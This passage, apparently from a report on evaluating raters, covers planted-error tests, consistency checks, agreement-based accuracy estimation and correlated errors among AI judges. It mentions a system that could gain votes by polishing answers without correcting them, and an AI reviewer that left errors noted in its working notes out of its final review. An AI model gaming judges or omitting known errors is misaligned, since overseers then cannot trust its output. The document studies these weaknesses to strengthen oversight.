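Kocmi and colleagues tested whether raters notice damaged translations as part of their comparison of ESA and MQM. They replaced part of some translations with random words, as if "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw both the intact and the damaged version within 100 passages. ESA raters scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases and MQM raters in 78%. MQM raters marked the random words as an error 76% of the time and ESA raters 56%, although an ESA rater can also lower the score without marking anything.

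The MQM raters who had marked far fewer errors than an earlier group left about a quarter of these glaring errors unmarked, so inattention probably explains part of the difference between the groups.

Specialists can miss even more when the errors are less obvious. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes an experiment that sent three papers, each with nine major errors added, to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine. We can't tell from the misses alone whether reviewers lacked skill or care, but examining why they occurred can help. McAleese and colleagues did this for contractors who caught few inserted bugs, and found that the contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, even though they typically spent 50 minutes on a task.

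Planted errors also give an estimate of how many natural errors raters miss. If raters catch 60% of the planted errors and mark three natural ones per passage, each passage should contain about five natural errors (3/0.6). But if natural errors are harder to notice and raters catch only 20% of them, there are about 15 (3/0.2).

Natural errors may well be much harder to catch than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) tested its own AI reviewer on 1,164 altered copies of 257 AI papers, each with one contradiction written by a language model. The reviewer caught more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it identified the mistake in only 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar concern counts. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notes were vague,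 which may explain part of the drop. The reviewer ran on a model from 2025, and newer models may do better on both sets.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, partly because many contradict an intact passage elsewhere in the same text. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the tester changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place, but the results still report 2.25. A reader can catch this by comparing the two numbers, whereas a real mistake in the measurement would appear consistently throughout the paper. Inserted text can also fit poorly with the sentences around it, as people found with 34% of the 50 contradictions that Teo and colleagues had them read.

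Planted errors that look natural may still differ from the errors people actually make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people mistook 84% of faulty programs written by a language model for students' work. The model mostly produced bugs with a single cause, such as a wrong condition, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the study's named categories.

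Testers can avoid some of these problems by using real mistakes that came to light later, as Teo and colleagues did with the withdrawn papers. But somebody still had to find those mistakes, and nobody can plant a kind of error that no one has recognised, so a high detection rate never shows that raters catch everything. A low rate is more informative, because raters who miss errors that are probably easier than natural ones are likely to miss natural ones too.

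A judge who doesn't report an error may also have noticed it and left it out. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, the best result among the systems tested. Some of the other errors appeared in its working notes but not in its final review. People can also leave out errors they consider too small to mention.

The same method can reveal a reversal. A tester can plant the same error in a plain answer and in a polished version of it. If raters catch the error less often in the polished version, a system could gain votes by polishing its answers without correcting them.

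Repeating a test with planted errors shows whether a judge is getting worse. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) examined a program that checks translated manuals for farm machinery by translating them back and comparing details. Further training of its language model raised the COMET score of the back-translations from 80.0 to 84.9, but the share of planted errors the program caught fell from 81% to 65%. For weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", it fell from 94% to 30%. A team that tracked only the COMET score would have thought the checker had improved. The model had probably learned to write what manuals normally contain, even where the translation differed.

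### Repeated ratings and consistency checks

Asking raters to judge the same work twice shows how much of a score is noise. Kocmi and colleagues had their raters repeat the task after two months. A rater's two ESA scores for a passage correlated at 0.40, and the two MQM scores at 0.19. Only 29% of the MQM raters' error marks overlapped with a mark from the other round.

If the noise in the two rounds is independent, a single ESA score should correlate with true quality at no more than about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40), and a single MQM score at no more than about 0.43. But repeating the ratings can't reveal a stable bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

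*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a variation that helps explain why raters disagree. Raters review error marks that may be their own, another rater's or a program's, without knowing which. A rater who accepts a mark they didn't make the first time probably overlooked the error, while one who deletes it probably doesn't consider it an error. Some raters may accept marks just because they are there, so including a few false ones would help.

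Consistency checks look for answers that contradict each other, which can be found even when nobody knows which answer is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied them to Leela, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Rotating a chess position that has no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), it varied by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then changed this to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended, so even a beginner can see that at least one of those evaluations is badly wrong.

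Random testing finds few such failures in a strong system. A deliberate search for bad positions found up to nine times as many. Eight times as much calculation per position made the engine stronger but reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Similar checks work for human raters, and the tester doesn't need to know which translation is best to use them. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake, unless the three are equally good. Swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change the verdict, and correcting one error in a translation shouldn't lower its score.

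Passing these checks proves little, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts themselves about an event and its opposite. Judges can also learn to satisfy one check without becoming more consistent overall. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of strongly contradictory pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became no more consistent.

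### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Under some conditions, a tester can work out raters' accuracy from how often they agree alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known method, for medical records in which the patient's true response is unknown.

A simple case shows why this is possible. Three raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a translation contains a serious error. Half of the correct answers are yes, each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and the raters' errors are independent. If two of them are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

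agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for their three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of the questions, the left side of each equation is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36. Then 2p − 1 is 0.6 for each rater, so each rater's accuracy p is 0.8. An accuracy of 0.2 for all three would fit equally well, so the tester has to assume that raters do better than guessing.

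The raters don't have to be equally good. If raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a general form for any number of raters and for questions where yes and no aren't equally common.

Dawid and Skene's method starts from a guess at the correct answers, often the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

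The equations work only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose three raters share a blind spot that makes them give the same wrong answers to 30% of the questions, and they answer the rest correctly. They always agree, so the equations give each an accuracy of 100% when it is really 70%.

A smaller blind spot also distorts the estimate. If the raters who were right 80% of the time share a blind spot covering 10% of the questions, their true accuracy falls to 72%. But they agree 71.2% of the time, so the accuracy estimated from their agreement rises to about 83%. Training a system on raters' votes could have this effect, since an answer that exploits a weakness the raters share misleads many of them at once.

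The method can even identify the wrong person as the expert. Suppose two raters share the 30% blind spot and a third is always right. The first two agree with each other every time and with the third 70% of the time. The equations give the first two an accuracy of 100% and the expert 70%. A team that pooled many crowd workers with a few professional translators could likewise conclude that the professionals were the weak raters. Parisi and colleagues show that their method can withstand a small group with a shared bias, but that doesn't help when the majority shares it.

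With only three raters, all three agreement rates are needed to solve for the three unknown accuracies, so none are left to test the assumption that the raters are independent. A fourth rater adds three more rates but only one more unknown accuracy, so the rates can contradict that assumption. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses this idea, solving the equations for every group of three among four classifiers.

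Such checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated about 500,000 data sets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Standard checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The estimated share of sick patients that the two related tests detect was typically about 9 percentage points too high.

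Even a flawed estimate can be better than trusting one judge completely. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that wrongly assuming independence does much less harm than treating an imperfect test as perfect. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used logical rules as well as agreement, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two exclusive categories. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets. Such a rule can expose an error that all the raters share if their answers break it.

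### Shared errors among AI judges

Companies often have several language models judge the same work and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. But evidence since 2025 suggests that these models share many errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to each other's, even when they came from different developers.

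The cost of shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors that correlate at c on average, their average verdict is about as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/4.1, or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the number above 2.6.

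When all nine judges agreed, they differed from the majority of 100 people 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. On ambiguous sentences, differing from the majority may not be a mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help, reaching 70.7% accuracy against 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

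Kohli estimates that human panels on the same kinds of task were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This is a rough comparison because it set ten simulated people against nine models, and because the people's own answers determined which label counted as correct.

Newer models are more accurate but seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

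Mistakes in the reference labels could explain much of this result. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges will seem to err together on the mislabelled items. Each judge's measured accuracy would be about 91%, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that random label mistakes hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would make little difference. For the strongest judges, only rechecking the disputed items can show whether the judges or the labels were wrong.

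Using a more varied panel makes errors less alike but can lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Outcomes

Some work can be checked by its outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, a forecast comes true, or a chess engine wins. These outcomes are the most direct way to learn that raters prefer the worse of two systems, because they don't depend on what any rater can see.

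An outcome test for translation could involve giving people translated instructions and counting how many complete the task correctly. The readers wouldn't need to know the source language. The test needs many readers when the systems are similar in quality. If 95% succeed with one translation and 93% with the other, it takes about 2,200 readers per translation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also miss errors that don't affect the task, so it suits safety manuals better than novels.

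Outcomes are often incomplete. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and winning a game doesn't show which moves were good. Forecasts can take years to resolve, and some of the questions Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 were about 2040.

Other decisions make it impossible to observe the outcome that would show whether they were right. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A client who follows a lawyer's advice never learns what would have happened otherwise. A badly drafted clause in a contract may do no harm until there is a dispute, and by then the drafting system may be long out of use. Research proposals have outcomes, but these usually come too late to help anyone choose among the proposals. A poem or a literary translation may have no outcome apart from how readers respond.

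When the outcomes of the tasks aren't known, a tester can check the raters on similar tasks whose outcomes are. This assumes that the raters have the same strengths and blind spots on both sets of tasks, which is more plausible for two kinds of forecast than for a coding problem and a moral question.

### Signs of each explanation

When raters stop separating the leading systems, the cause may be range restriction, loss of resolution, reversal, or a combination of these. The table shows what to expect from each cause, given enough data. Agreement among raters is the least reliable sign, because raters who share a blind spot can still agree.

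| Evidence | Range restriction | Loss of resolution | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trusted scores, where they exist | Falls about as far as the formula predicts | Falls further, to around zero | Stays negative across many systems |
| More ratings of the same kind | A small but correct difference slowly emerges | The order keeps changing | The worse system's lead becomes more certain |
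| Planted errors like those that separate the systems | Raters catch as many as before | Raters miss most of them, at similar rates for each system | Raters miss more of them in the worse system's output |
| Agreement among raters | Low for close systems, normal for work with clear differences | Usually low, even when the work differs in quality | Often high |
| Outcomes | The systems do about equally well | The systems do differently, but raters score them alike | The system with the lower score does better |
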